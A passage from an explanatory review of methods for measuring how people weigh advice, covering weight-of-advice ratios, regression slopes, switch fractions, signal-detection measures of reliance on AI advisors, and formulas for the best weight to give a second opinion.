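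To measure this, experimenters need some judgements made without advice, either from a separate control group or from the same participants. In the colour experiment, participants saw no recommendation on a fifth of the trials and just answered again. In earlier work, such trials had also discouraged participants from rushing their first responses.

A researcher can also calculate weights for judges in a control group, using advice they never saw. If their answers shift a tenth of the way toward that advice anyway, a weight of 0.4 among judges who did see it overstates the advisor's influence.

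### Regression weights

Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose to estimate the weight without dividing at all. They object that the ratio mixes what the judge produces, the final estimate, with what goes into it, the initial estimate and the advice. Their regression keeps the two apart:

final = ω × advice + (1 − ω) × initial + ε

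The weight of advice is now ω, and ε is an error term, the part of the final estimate that a weighted average does not account for. The weight can differ between judges and between questions:

ω for judge i on question j = β₀ + αᵢ + αⱼ

Here β₀ is the average weight, αᵢ is how much more or less weight this judge gives to advice in general, and αⱼ is how much more or less people give it on this question. This is a mixed-effects model, which combines overall averages with individual deviations. The researcher can add terms to the second equation, such as one for what the judge knows about the advisor.

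Subtracting the initial estimate from both sides of the first equation shows how it relates to the old formula:

final − initial = ω × (advice − initial) + ε

So ω is the slope of a line through the origin, with the advice distance on the horizontal axis and the judge's movement on the vertical one. In the simplest case, with a single ω for all the data, the usual least-squares method gives:

ω = sum of (distance × movement) / sum of (distance²)

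For the judge who twice went from 100 to 105, the distances were 2 and 50, and the movement was 5 both times. The slope is (2 × 5 + 50 × 5) / (2² + 50²) = 260 / 2,504, or about 0.10. The plain mean was 1.3, and truncation would lower it only to 0.55. The slope is an average that counts each individual weight in proportion to its squared distance, so the answer to advice of 150 counts 625 times as much as the answer to advice of 102.

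Fitting a slope avoids the extreme ratios. There is no need to truncate, because an answer that goes past the advice, or moves away from it, is just a point some distance from the line. A trial on which the advice equals the initial estimate can stay in the data, although it adds nothing to the slope. *In human–machine trust* recommends a slope for similar reasons, arguing that truncation discards information and probably introduces bias.

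Regression can also estimate a separate weight for each of several advisors. Rebholz and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which judges saw several pieces of advice together, and found no evidence that the judges weighted the pieces differently. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, used the same general approach with 69 participants who forecast outcomes for a city. When two AI systems gave recommendations, participants put some weight on each and roughly a third on their own initial judgement.

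Rebholz, Biella and Hütter grant in their conference talk *Reassessing selected wisdom of crowds findings by process-consistent statistical modeling* that the ratio is easier to calculate and interpret than regression. Regression also has its own assumptions.

One assumption behind the regression slope is that a judge covers the same share of the gap whether the advice is near or far. Researchers can add terms for a curve, but if they don't and people do respond differently to distant advice, the slope will mostly reflect the distant cases. Similarly, if some questions have answers in the thousands and others in the tens, the large numbers dominate the slope unless the researcher first puts all the questions on a common scale.

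The regression also treats the initial estimate as the judge's true belief. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, who believes the answer is 1885 and ignores the advisor's 1830, first types 1905 on one occasion and 1865 on another, then returns to 1885 both times. The slope is 0.12 when it should be 0. So a control condition is as necessary for the regression as for the ratio.

Like an average ratio, an average slope may not match how anyone actually responds to advice. A judge who adopts the advice 40% of the time and otherwise ignores it will have a slope of about 0.4. The dual hurdle model would detect this pattern, but it can't accommodate answers outside the range, which the regression can handle. A researcher whose data include both refusals and answers outside the range has reason to fit both models.

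### Certainty

Every measure so far starts from a single best guess. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, argue that this is too narrow a view of heeding advice. People also have some idea of how likely other answers are, and advice can change that without changing their best guess.

For example, a judge estimates that the canal opened in 1905 and feels 95% sure that it opened between 1860 and 1950. A well-informed advisor says 1904. The judge keeps 1905, so the weight of advice is 0, but now feels 95% sure that the date lies between 1890 and 1920. The advice has had an effect, and a harmful one, because the judge's range no longer includes the true date.

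In several experiments, Soll and colleagues varied the quality of the advisor and measured how closely the advice agreed with the participant's first opinion. When a good advisor largely agreed, participants hardly changed their best guesses, so their accuracy hardly improved, but their confidence rose significantly. To capture such changes, Soll and colleagues introduced a measure called the influence of advice, which reflects how a person revises the whole probability distribution, meaning the probabilities they give to all the possible answers.

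Soll and colleagues conclude that people take more advice than researchers had suspected. The finding that people underweight advice in their best guesses still stands, and Soll and colleagues accept that more weight would make those guesses more accurate. But the extra influence may not help people, because most are already overconfident and advice that agrees with them can make them more so.

### What a careful study reports

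Studies should report the distribution of weights before any truncation, using a histogram and the shares at exactly 0, at exactly 1, in between and outside the range. They should also report results for individual judges, because a pooled histogram can't show whether the same people sometimes choose one of the two estimates and sometimes compromise, or whether different people do each. Each judge must answer enough questions to reveal a habit.

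The report should also state how many weights were undefined or out of range, what the researchers did with them, and whether the conclusion holds under a different rule. Researchers can avoid much of this trouble when they design the study. When Yaniv made up advice that was always at least 15 years from the judge's own date, no weight could be undefined, and a small slip could not produce an enormous weight.

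It helps to report the regression slope alongside the mean weight. If the two differ widely, the cause is usually the responses to advice close to the judge's first estimate, where either the ratio is unstable or people really do behave differently. A no-advice condition shows how much judges would have revised their estimates anyway. Asking judges for a range or a confidence level both before and after the advice lets researchers detect effects on those whose best guess did not change.

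It is still unclear how often the choice of measure changes a study's conclusions. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* lists measures based on formulas, regressions, simple matches between recommendation and choice, and people's own reports of how much advice they used. It notes that researchers don't know how well these agree, even for human advisors, and calls for studies that apply all of them to the same decisions.

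Published averages are no help with that question, so researchers should share the initial estimate, the advice and the final estimate for every trial. Himmelstein and Budescu could look for refusals in older experiments only because they had the individual responses. Bailey and colleagues had to use software to read some of their averages off published graphs, and left out several studies because the authors did not reply or no longer had the data.

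## How is advice taking measured when the answer is a choice and not a number?

The weight of advice and the regression slope both depend on distances between answers. Diagnoses don't have such distances. If a dermatologist thinks a mole is benign and a colleague calls it malignant, the dermatologist can't choose a diagnosis 40% of the way from one to the other.

When the answer is a choice, researchers count how often judges end up with the advised option. With two options, a researcher could still use the formula by coding benign as 0 and malignant as 1. The weight would be 0 if the dermatologist kept the diagnosis after a colleague disagreed, 1 if they changed it, and undefined if the colleague agreed. The formula doesn't work with three or more possible diagnoses, because the codes are arbitrary. Coding eczema as 1, psoriasis as 2 and ringworm as 3 doesn't put psoriasis halfway between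 the others.

### Agreement, switches and acceptance rates

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people rely on AI systems, defines two common counts:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions

switch fraction = switches to the advised option / initial disagreements

The agreement fraction is easy to collect because it needs no initial answer. But it can't distinguish a judge who follows the advice from one who already held the same view, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

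The switch fraction, like the weight of advice, requires people to give an initial answer before they see the advice. In an experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants chose left or right, saw their choice next to that of another participant or a computer algorithm, and pressed a key to keep or reverse their own choice.

The switch fraction excludes cases where the judge already agreed with the advisor, but it doesn't separate changes that improve the answer from changes that make it worse. As with numerical estimates, it can also include changes of mind that have nothing to do with the advice, because on a yes-or-no question, a judge who disagrees with the advisor and then changes their answer can only change it to the advised one.

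Researchers separate good switches from bad ones by calculating how often judges accept correct advice after starting out wrong, and how often they accept wrong advice after starting out right. In research on AI, the share of correct advice that judges accept in the first case is called relative AI reliance, and the share of wrong advice that they resist in the second is called relative self-reliance. Neither rate alone distinguishes skill at judging advice from willingness to take it. A judge who accepts 90% of correct advice may be good at recognising it, or may accept nearly all advice.

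Suppose that a judge is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the advisor in 80, and that their errors are independent. The cases then divide as follows:

- Both are right in 56 (0.7 × 0.8 × 100).
- The judge is wrong and the advisor right in 24.
- The judge is right and the advisor wrong in 14.
- Both are wrong in 6.

When there are only two possible answers, two people who are both wrong have given the same one. So the judge and advisor agree in 62 cases and disagree in 38. The table shows how four judges would score if they never changed an answer that the advisor agreed with.

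| What the judge does in disagreements | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final answers right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70 |
| Switches in half, at random | 81% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75 |
| Accepts most correct advice and little wrong advice | 84% | 58% | 80% | 20% | 86.4 |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80 |

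The judge who ignores every recommendation still has an agreement fraction of 62%. The judge who switches at random and the judge who picks out most of the good advice differ by only 3 percentage points in agreement and 8 percentage points in switching. However, the judge who picks out good advice gets over 11 more answers right.

### The signal-detection account

Signal detection theory is a way of separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to disagreements between a person and an AI advisor. The hit rate (HR) is the share of correct advice that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong advice that the judge accepts. If the judge is right with probability p and the advisor with probability q, and their errors are independent, then:

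final accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p)q × HR

The judge ends up right if both were right from the start, if the judge was right and rejected wrong advice, or if the judge was wrong and accepted correct advice. For the judge who switches in half of the disagreements at random, both rates are 0.5:

0.56 + 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.75

For the judge who accepts 80% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice:

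0.56 + 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.864

In every 100 cases, this second judge accepts correct advice 19.2 times and wrong advice 2.8 times, which makes 22 switches in 38 disagreements, or 58%. A judge who switched just as often but at random would end with about 76 right answers. Switching more often therefore accounts for less than one of the 11 extra correct answers, and the rest come from switching in the right cases.

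Two further numbers summarise the rates:

discrimination: d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The response bias, c, is positive when the judge tends to reject advice whatever its quality and negative when the judge tends to accept it. Both judges in the calculation have a c of 0, but d′ is 0 for the one who switches at random and 1.68 for the other.

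A bias of 0 is not always best. In the example, the advisor is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, so the judge should lean toward accepting. If the better judge's bias fell to −0.3 with the same d′, they would accept 87% of the correct advice and 29% of the wrong advice, and get 86.8 answers right instead of 86.4. Bias matters much more for a judge who can't tell correct advice from wrong advice at all. Such a judge gets 75 answers right by accepting half the advice and 80 by accepting all of it.

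An experiment on used-car prices shows why researchers need both rates. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw its explanations and its separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details.

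The fuller display raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9% because it made participants more willing to agree with the AI, which was usually right. They followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%), so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that they used advice better. They would have been more accurate still if they had always agreed with the AI. Mishra and colleagues did not record initial answers, so these rates include people who would have given the same answer without the AI.

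### Advice compared with independent answers

Berger and colleagues used signal detection to explain why people often gain less from AI advice than they could. They compared ordinary advice with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI answer separately. If the two agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

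They reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. To simulate the tree, they formed every possible pair of the answers people had given without AI advice. The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

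The gain came from the disagreements, which made up about a third of all cases.

| Response to a disagreement | When the AI was right (21% of cases) | When the AI was wrong (13% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| People shown the advice | Accepted it 34% of the time | Rejected it 80% of the time |
| Independent tie-breakers | Sided with the AI 71% of the time | Sided against it 47% of the time |

For people shown the advice, these rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6, which means they were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to accept it. The tie-breakers were worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes, but disagreements in which the AI was wrong were less common than those in which it was right. In 100 cases, tie-breakers would settle about 21 disagreements correctly, and people shown the advice about 17 or 18.

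In the worked example, a judge who accepted advice at these rates would end with about 75 right answers, no better than the judge who switches at random. A tie-breaker who is right 70% of the time would raise the total to about 83. This gain is larger than the one Berger and colleagues found, because the example assumes that everyone's errors are independent. Their tie-breakers were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong, which suggests that people and AI tend to fail on the same cases.

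There are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison. First, the tree uses an extra person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so part of its advantage may come from the additional human judgement rather than from independence. Second, nobody in these datasets knew they were breaking a tie, and people who knew might think longer or defer to the AI.

Berger and colleagues also had to infer some of the acceptance rates, because in four of the ten datasets no one answered the same case both before and after advice. For these, they compared an unadvised group with an advised one. If 60% of the unadvised group disagree with the AI on a case and 45% of the advised group do, the inferred acceptance rate is 15/60, or 25%. This method assumes the two groups would have started with the same answers, and it misses switches in opposite directions that cancel out.

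When the AI explained its answers, the tree was still more accurate in 11 of 16 conditions, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those last three all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. A second person's judgement on that task was little better than a guess, so it was a poor way to break ties, and people would have done better to accept more of the AI's advice.

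### Advice from several AIs

A judge with several advisors sees both what they recommend and how much they agree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how this agreement affects whether people switch their answers. In their main experiment, 260 people in Japan made 50 yes-or-no predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. Between their initial and final answers, they read advice with short explanations from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%), while the participants' initial answers were right 64% of the time.

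On two of the three tasks, people did better with three AIs than with one. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of AIs made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

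The number of AIs had no significant effect on the switch fraction in any task. The agreement fraction rose on the reoffending task, from 0.80 with one AI to 0.85 with five, but Tsuchiya and Baba did not count this as greater reliance because none of their other measures rose significantly.

Whether the AIs agreed with one another mattered much more. These are the results for panels of three, where "advice" means the majority's answer:

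| Task | Switch fraction, all three agree | Switch fraction, two against one | Correct advice accepted (agree / split) | Wrong advice resisted (agree / split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.21 / 0.60 |
| Reoffending | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.54 / 0.31 | 0.42 / 0.75 |
| Dating | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.32 / 0.65 |

Participants accepted more advice, both correct and wrong, when all three AIs agreed than when they split. On the income task, for example, the average acceptance rates correspond to a response bias of about −1.0 with a unanimous panel and 0.2 with a split one. Participants also got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, but d′ rose only from about 0.15 to about 0.5.

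Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the extra switching partly to pressure to conform. Some participants did report feeling pushed, but unanimity is also evidence that the advice is right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) show in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that when 14 independent advisors are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% when the vote is 8 to 6. So a judge who gives less weight to a narrow majority may be reasoning well rather than getting confused.

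Larger panels also split more often. Three independent advisors who are each 70% accurate would all agree in 37% of cases, while five would all agree in only 17%. This could help explain why five AIs did not outperform three, since participants did not gain significantly from a panel that split three to two. But the AIs in the experiment were not independent, and the cases that divided them were probably harder for people too. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign unanimous and split panels at random, so they can't fully separate the effect of a split from the difficulty of the case.

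### Confidence ratings

Counting switches is a coarse measure. If a viewer goes from 95% sure that a video is fake to 55% sure, the switch fraction doesn't change. A viewer who goes from 55% sure that it is fake to 55% sure that it is real has changed their judgement much less, but counts as a switch. Confidence ratings from before and after the advice would show both changes.

With confidence ratings, researchers can also use the cases in which judge and advisor agree, which the switch fraction leaves out. In the worked example, they agree in 62 cases out of 100, and their shared answer is right in 56 of those. So a judge who is normally right 70% of the time should be about 90% confident after hearing the advisor agree.

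Independent agreement can justify more confidence than either person had alone, so the weight of advice can be misleading even when choices are turned into probabilities. If the judge starts at 70%, the advisor reports 80% and the judge correctly ends at 90%, the formula gives a weight of 2. Truncation would then reduce the weight to 1, even though the judge responded sensibly.

Tsuchiya and Baba asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 6. With three AIs on the income task, confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.41 after unanimous advice and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after split advice. They suggest that even a single dissenting AI makes people more cautious. The results for panels of three fit this explanation, but when one of five AIs dissented, confidence did not fall in any task.

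A single confidence rating after the decision is harder to interpret. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, confidence averaged 70 when participants' decisions matched the advice and 55.6 when they did not. The advice may have reassured them, but easy questions would produce the same pattern, because people are more confident and agree with the advisor more often when the answer is obvious.

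*I know better! Emerging metacognition allows adolescents to ignore false advice* deals with this problem by measuring confidence as well as choice. Participants decide which of two kinds of alien is more numerous in a brief display, then rate their confidence from "total guess" to "totally certain". On half of the trials they then see advice, which is right 70% of the time, and can revise their choice before rating their confidence again.

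Asking for a probability can also show benefits of advice that a choice alone would miss. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, both as a probability and as a yes-or-no answer. With AI advice, people's probabilities scored better than unaided human predictions, but their yes-or-no answers scored about the same. The two kinds of answer did not consistently match, so researchers studying decisions still have to ask for the decisions themselves.

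### What researchers mean by appropriate reliance

Research on AI advice often uses the term "appropriate reliance", usually to mean accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three versions of this idea:

- **Traditional** (10 studies): compare the final decision with the quality of the advice, whatever the judge thought at first.
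- **Appropriateness** (10 studies): look only at disagreements in which either the judge or the AI was right, and report the share of correct advice accepted and the share of wrong advice resisted.
- **Dominance** (2 studies): ask whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful, using all eight combinations of right and wrong for the initial answer, the advice and the final answer.

The traditional and appropriateness views can classify the same decision differently. If a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis and keeps it after the AI agrees, the traditional view treats this as over-reliance, even though the doctor might have kept the diagnosis without the AI. Under the appropriateness view, the case is left out. This avoids that misclassification but also omits any harm from false reassurance, since the AI's agreement may lead a doctor to skip a test they would otherwise have ordered.

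Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Suppose the judge has no way to tell who is right in any of the 38 disagreements in the worked example. The judge should then accept the advice every time, because the advisor is right in 24 of them and the judge in only 14. On the usual definition, this judge has over-relied 14 times, despite following the best available policy.

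One proposal defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and appropriate reliance as the level a rational decision-maker would choose with the same information. In this example that level is 100%. A judge who switches at random half the time relies too little and gets 5 fewer answers right.

Their framework then divides a judge's losses in two. Reliance loss comes from following advice too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. They applied this to an experiment that used law school admission test questions. The researchers who ran the experiment had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did accept advice too often, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

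The size of that loss depends on how much a rational person could have known. For their main analysis, Guo and colleagues calculated the rational benchmark from the same data they were scoring, which makes good and bad advice look easier to tell apart than they were. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious benchmark. Even so, a large discrimination loss doesn't prove that people overlooked clues they could have used.

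All of these definitions require a clear recommendation and a correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversations with chatbots often have neither. A chatbot may give arguments for both options, and a user may accept its reasoning but reject its conclusion. They suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text the user adopts, and defining over-reliance as relying on the chatbot without achieving the desired outcome. But Guo and colleagues' objection also applies to that definition, since a person can follow good advice and still be unlucky.

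## How much weight should advice get, and what does too little cost?

Giving advice little weight is a mistake only if giving it more would have made the judge more accurate. For numerical estimates, the best weight depends on how large the judge's and the advisor's errors tend to be and whether the two tend to make the same errors.

### The best weight for two independent estimates

Suppose first that neither person tends to guess too high or too low, and that one person's error reveals nothing about the other's. Write σⱼ² for the judge's error variance, the average squared distance between the judge's initial estimates and the truth, and σₐ² for the advisor's. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the error variance of the final estimate is:

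V(w) = (1 − w)²σⱼ² + w²σₐ²

As w rises, the judge's errors count for less and the advisor's for more. The variance is lowest where the slope of this curve is zero:

−2(1 − w)σⱼ² + 2wσₐ² = 0

best weight = σⱼ² / (σⱼ² + σₐ²)

If both people are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, and moving to the midpoint halves the error variance. If the judge's variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, the best weight is 3/4. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, give this example and write the same result in terms of the ability ratio, m = σₐ²/σⱼ²:

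best weight = 1 / (1 + m)

Variances exaggerate differences in skill because they square the errors. A judge with three times the advisor's variance typically makes errors only about 1.7 times as large. Such a judge's estimate is still useful, because giving the advice a weight of 0.75 produces a final variance of 0.25² × 3 + 0.75² × 1 = 0.75, which is lower than the advisor's variance of 1.

The formula also shows what a wrong weight costs. The extra variance grows with the square of the distance from the best weight, so:

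share of the possible improvement lost = (1 − actual weight / best weight)²

A judge who moves half as far toward the advice as they should loses a quarter of the possible reduction in variance, while one who moves two-thirds as far loses only a ninth.

### Bracketing, shared bias and correlated errors

Compromise cancels errors only when they are in opposite directions. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, two estimates "bracket" the truth if they fall on different sides of it. The judge's 1905 and the advisor's 1830 bracket the opening of the Suez Canal in 1869. They are wrong by 36 and 39 years, but their midpoint is wrong by only 1.5. If the advisor had said 1890, both dates would be too late, and the midpoint would be wrong by 28.5 years, the average of the two errors, 36 and 21.

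The midpoint of two estimates is never further from the truth than the two estimates are on average, and it is closer whenever one is too high and the other too low. Many people don't expect this. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, described to 96 adults five forecasters of cinema attendance whose average errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. When asked how large the error would be if a committee averaged all five forecasts, 67 answered 30, which would be right only if all five forecasters always erred in the same direction.

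Two independent estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth about half the time if each is as likely to be too high as too low, but less often if judge and advisor share a bias. Yaniv describes an estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error. Averaging can cancel random errors but not a shared bias, so if two people both date events 20 years too late on average, any compromise between their estimates will also be 20 years too late on average.

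Errors can also be correlated without any constant bias, for example when the judge and advisor learned their history from the same unreliable book. If two equally accurate people have errors with a correlation of ρ, the variance of their midpoint is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either person. Moving to the midpoint therefore reduces the variance by 50% when ρ is 0, by 25% when it is 0.5 and by 10% when it is 0.8. The best weight is 0.5 in all three cases, but the gain from using it shrinks as the correlation rises.

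On the Norwegian television show, the contestant and advisor erred in the same direction in 117 of 147 cases. If their errors followed a bell curve with no constant bias, their correlation would be about 0.8.

For people of unequal accuracy, correlation changes the best weight itself:

best weight = (σⱼ² − ρσⱼσₐ) / (σⱼ² + σₐ² − 2ρσⱼσₐ)

If the judge's errors have a variance of 3 and the advisor's have a variance of 1, the best weight on advice rises from 0.75 when the errors are independent to 0.94 when their correlation is 0.5. Above a correlation of about 0.58, the best weight is greater than 1. The judge then tends to make the advisor's mistakes in an exaggerated form, and can correct them by moving past the advice. Similarly, a judge who is much more accurate than the advisor but shares the advisor's mistakes should move slightly away from the advice. Researchers who truncate weights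 at 0 and 1 therefore rule out some answers that could be sensible.

An advisor who makes different mistakes from the judge can help more than a more accurate advisor who makes the same ones. If the judge's errors have a variance of 1, averaging with an equally accurate advisor whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the judge's reduces the variance to 0.9. Averaging with an advisor who has twice the judge's variance but makes independent errors reduces it to 0.75. Mannes and colleagues credit Hogarth with showing in 1978 that panels of less expert but independent people can likewise outperform panels of better-informed people who think alike.

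### When choosing beats averaging

To use the best weight, a judge has to know how accurate both people are. Soll and Larrick's PAR model compares two simpler policies, moving to the midpoint and picking whichever estimate seems better. The letters stand for the three things that decide which policy wins:

- **P** is the probability that the judge can tell who is more accurate.
- **A** is the difference in ability.
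- **R** is redundancy, meaning how much of the information in the two estimates is the same.

They conclude that judges should usually average their own estimate with the advisor's. Choosing one of the two estimates is better when the difference in ability is large and easy to spot, and its advantage grows when judge and advisor share a bias, because averaging then cancels less error.

A calculation with variances shows how demanding those conditions are. Suppose one person has an error variance of 9 and the other of 1, and their errors are independent. The midpoint of their estimates has a variance of (9 + 1)/4 = 2.5. A judge who picks the better person with probability q gets an average variance of q × 1 + (1 − q) × 9, which is below 2.5 only if q is above 81%. The table gives this threshold for other differences in ability. Soll and Larrick measured absolute errors instead of squared ones,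 so their thresholds differ.

| Less accurate person's variance, as a multiple of the other's | How often choosers must pick the better person (independent errors) | The same, if errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Choosing always loses | 90% |
| 3 | 100% | 78% |
| 4 | 92% | 75% |
| 9 | 81% | 72% |
| 16 | 78% | 72% |

Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. With independent errors, the threshold never falls below 75%, however bad the worse person is.

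Past performance may not be enough to meet these thresholds. Mannes and colleagues give the example of the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of about 50 economists. In January 2006 the newspaper named Sung Won Sohn the panel's most accurate forecaster of the previous six months. His forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

### Judges who misjudge the difference

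The PAR model leaves out the judges who settle on some other point between the two estimates. Bednarik and Schultze added this third policy, and allowed for judges who are wrong about how good they are. In their model, the judge acts as if the ability ratio were p × m instead of m. A judge with p = 1 sees the ratio correctly, and one with p = 3 believes that the advisor's variance is three times as large, relative to the judge's own, as it really is. The judge then gives the advice a weight of 1/(1 + pm), and the final variance as a share of the initial one is:

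m(1 + p²m) / (1 + pm)²

If a judge and her adviser are equally accurate (m = 1) but the judge believes she is three times as accurate (p = 3), she gives the advice a weight of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, when the best weight is 0.5. Her final variance is (1 + 9)/16 = 0.625 of her initial variance, compared with 0.5 if she had weighted the two estimates equally. She still gets three-quarters of the possible reduction in variance (37.5% out of 50%), despite badly overrating herself. If she had chosen one estimate instead of combining them, she would have kept her own and gained nothing.

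The next table covers other pairs with the same misjudgement, p = 3. The last three columns show how much of the judge's initial variance remains.

| Judge's variance compared with the advisor's | Best weight | Weight the judge gives | Variance left by weighting | By averaging | By choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times as large | 0.90 | 0.75 | 12.5% | 28% | 11% |
| Twice as large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 44% | 37.5% | 100% |
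| Equal | 0.50 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 50% | 100% |
| One third as large | 0.25 | 0.10 | 84% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing is the riskiest policy. It does slightly better than weighting in the first row, where the advisor is so good that even this judge notices. In the second row, the judge wrongly thinks she is the better of the two and ignores an advisor who would have halved her variance. Weighting is safer because the better estimate always gets some weight.

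Unequal weighting beats averaging only if the judge's weight is closer to the best weight than 0.5 is. When the best weight is 0.6, for example, only weights between 0.5 and 0.7 beat averaging. People of similar ability therefore do well to average, because a small error in choosing the weight is enough to cancel the benefit of unequal weighting.

### How much Yaniv's students lost

In Yaniv's first study, 30 students each dated 15 historical events and gave the advice a mean weight of 0.27. For 28 of them, the average weight was below 0.5, meaning they favoured their own estimates. The middle half of the students' averages ran from 0.19 to 0.47. After rounding, 58% of the 450 weights were 0.3 or less, 20% were between 0.4 and 0.6, and 22% were 0.7 or more.

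Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the weight on advice that would have made each answer most accurate. These weights averaged 0.44, which is 0.17 more than the students gave. For the Suez Canal question, with an initial estimate of 1905 and advice of 1830, the best weight is 36/75 = 0.48, because the canal opened in 1869.

Although the students gave the advice too little weight, their mean error fell by about a fifth, from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv then recalculated every final estimate with 0.17 added to the weight on advice, and split the students into halves by the accuracy of their initial estimates.

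| Students | Weight of advice | Initial error (years) | Final error | Error with 0.17 more weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate half | 0.20 | 46.3 | 38.9 | 37.8 |
| Less accurate half | 0.33 | 66.0 | 50.7 | 48.1 |

The extra weight would have reduced the final errors by only another 3% to 6%, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.107). Yaniv concludes that most of the benefit comes from considering a second opinion at all, and that its exact weight matters less. This matches the formula, under which a judge who gives an equally good, independent advisor a constant weight of 0.27 gets 79% of the possible reduction in variance.

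But Yaniv's calculation tests only one kind of improvement, adding 0.17 to every weight. This shifts all the answers in the direction of the advice without making the weights any less varied. A student who ignored one advisor and fully adopted another's date would go from weights of 0 and 1 to 0.17 and 1.17. Moving to the midpoint both times might have helped much more.

The benefit also depends on getting a real second opinion. In Yaniv's second study, 48 students received dates that other people had given, and their mean error fell from 50.1 years to 40.2. In the third, a computer derived the advice from each student's own estimate. The 76 students moved toward this advice, but their error hardly changed, going from 65.6 years to 63.4.

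### When discounting is a serious error

Discounting advice by a steady, moderate amount loses little accuracy when judge and advisor are about equally good. The pooled average weight on advice in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis is 0.39. A judge who always gave that weight to an equally good, independent advisor would get 95% of the possible reduction in variance.

Few judges are that steady, however. In the invented group from the discussion of the dual hurdle model, 40% of judges decline the advice, 15% adopt it and 45% go to the midpoint, which gives a mean weight of 0.375. If everyone gave the advice exactly that weight, they would get 94% of the possible gain. But if the estimates are equally good and the judges can't tell which one is closer, neither declining nor adopting the advice changes the expected variance. Only the 45% who compromise gain anything, so the group gets 45%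 of the possible gain, and most of the loss comes from judges choosing one estimate instead of combining the two.

Discounting also hurts accuracy when the advisor is much better than the judge. If the judge's error variance is nine times the advisor's, the best weight is 0.9. Bailey and colleagues found an average weight of 0.48 for advisors whom the experimenter had described as high quality. At that weight, this judge would miss 22% of the possible reduction in error variance, and their typical error would be about 1.7 times as large as at the best weight. By contrast, a judge who is better than the advisor risks giving the advice too much weight. In the last row of the table for p = 3, a judge who averaged the two estimates would gain nothing.

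*Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* suggests that people can recover some of the accuracy they lose by giving advice too little weight. In three studies, participants used other people's opinions to estimate the calories in foods. Those who suspended their own judgement before seeing the opinions were less egocentric and more accurate than those who could form an estimate first.

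### The philosophical dispute about disagreement between equals

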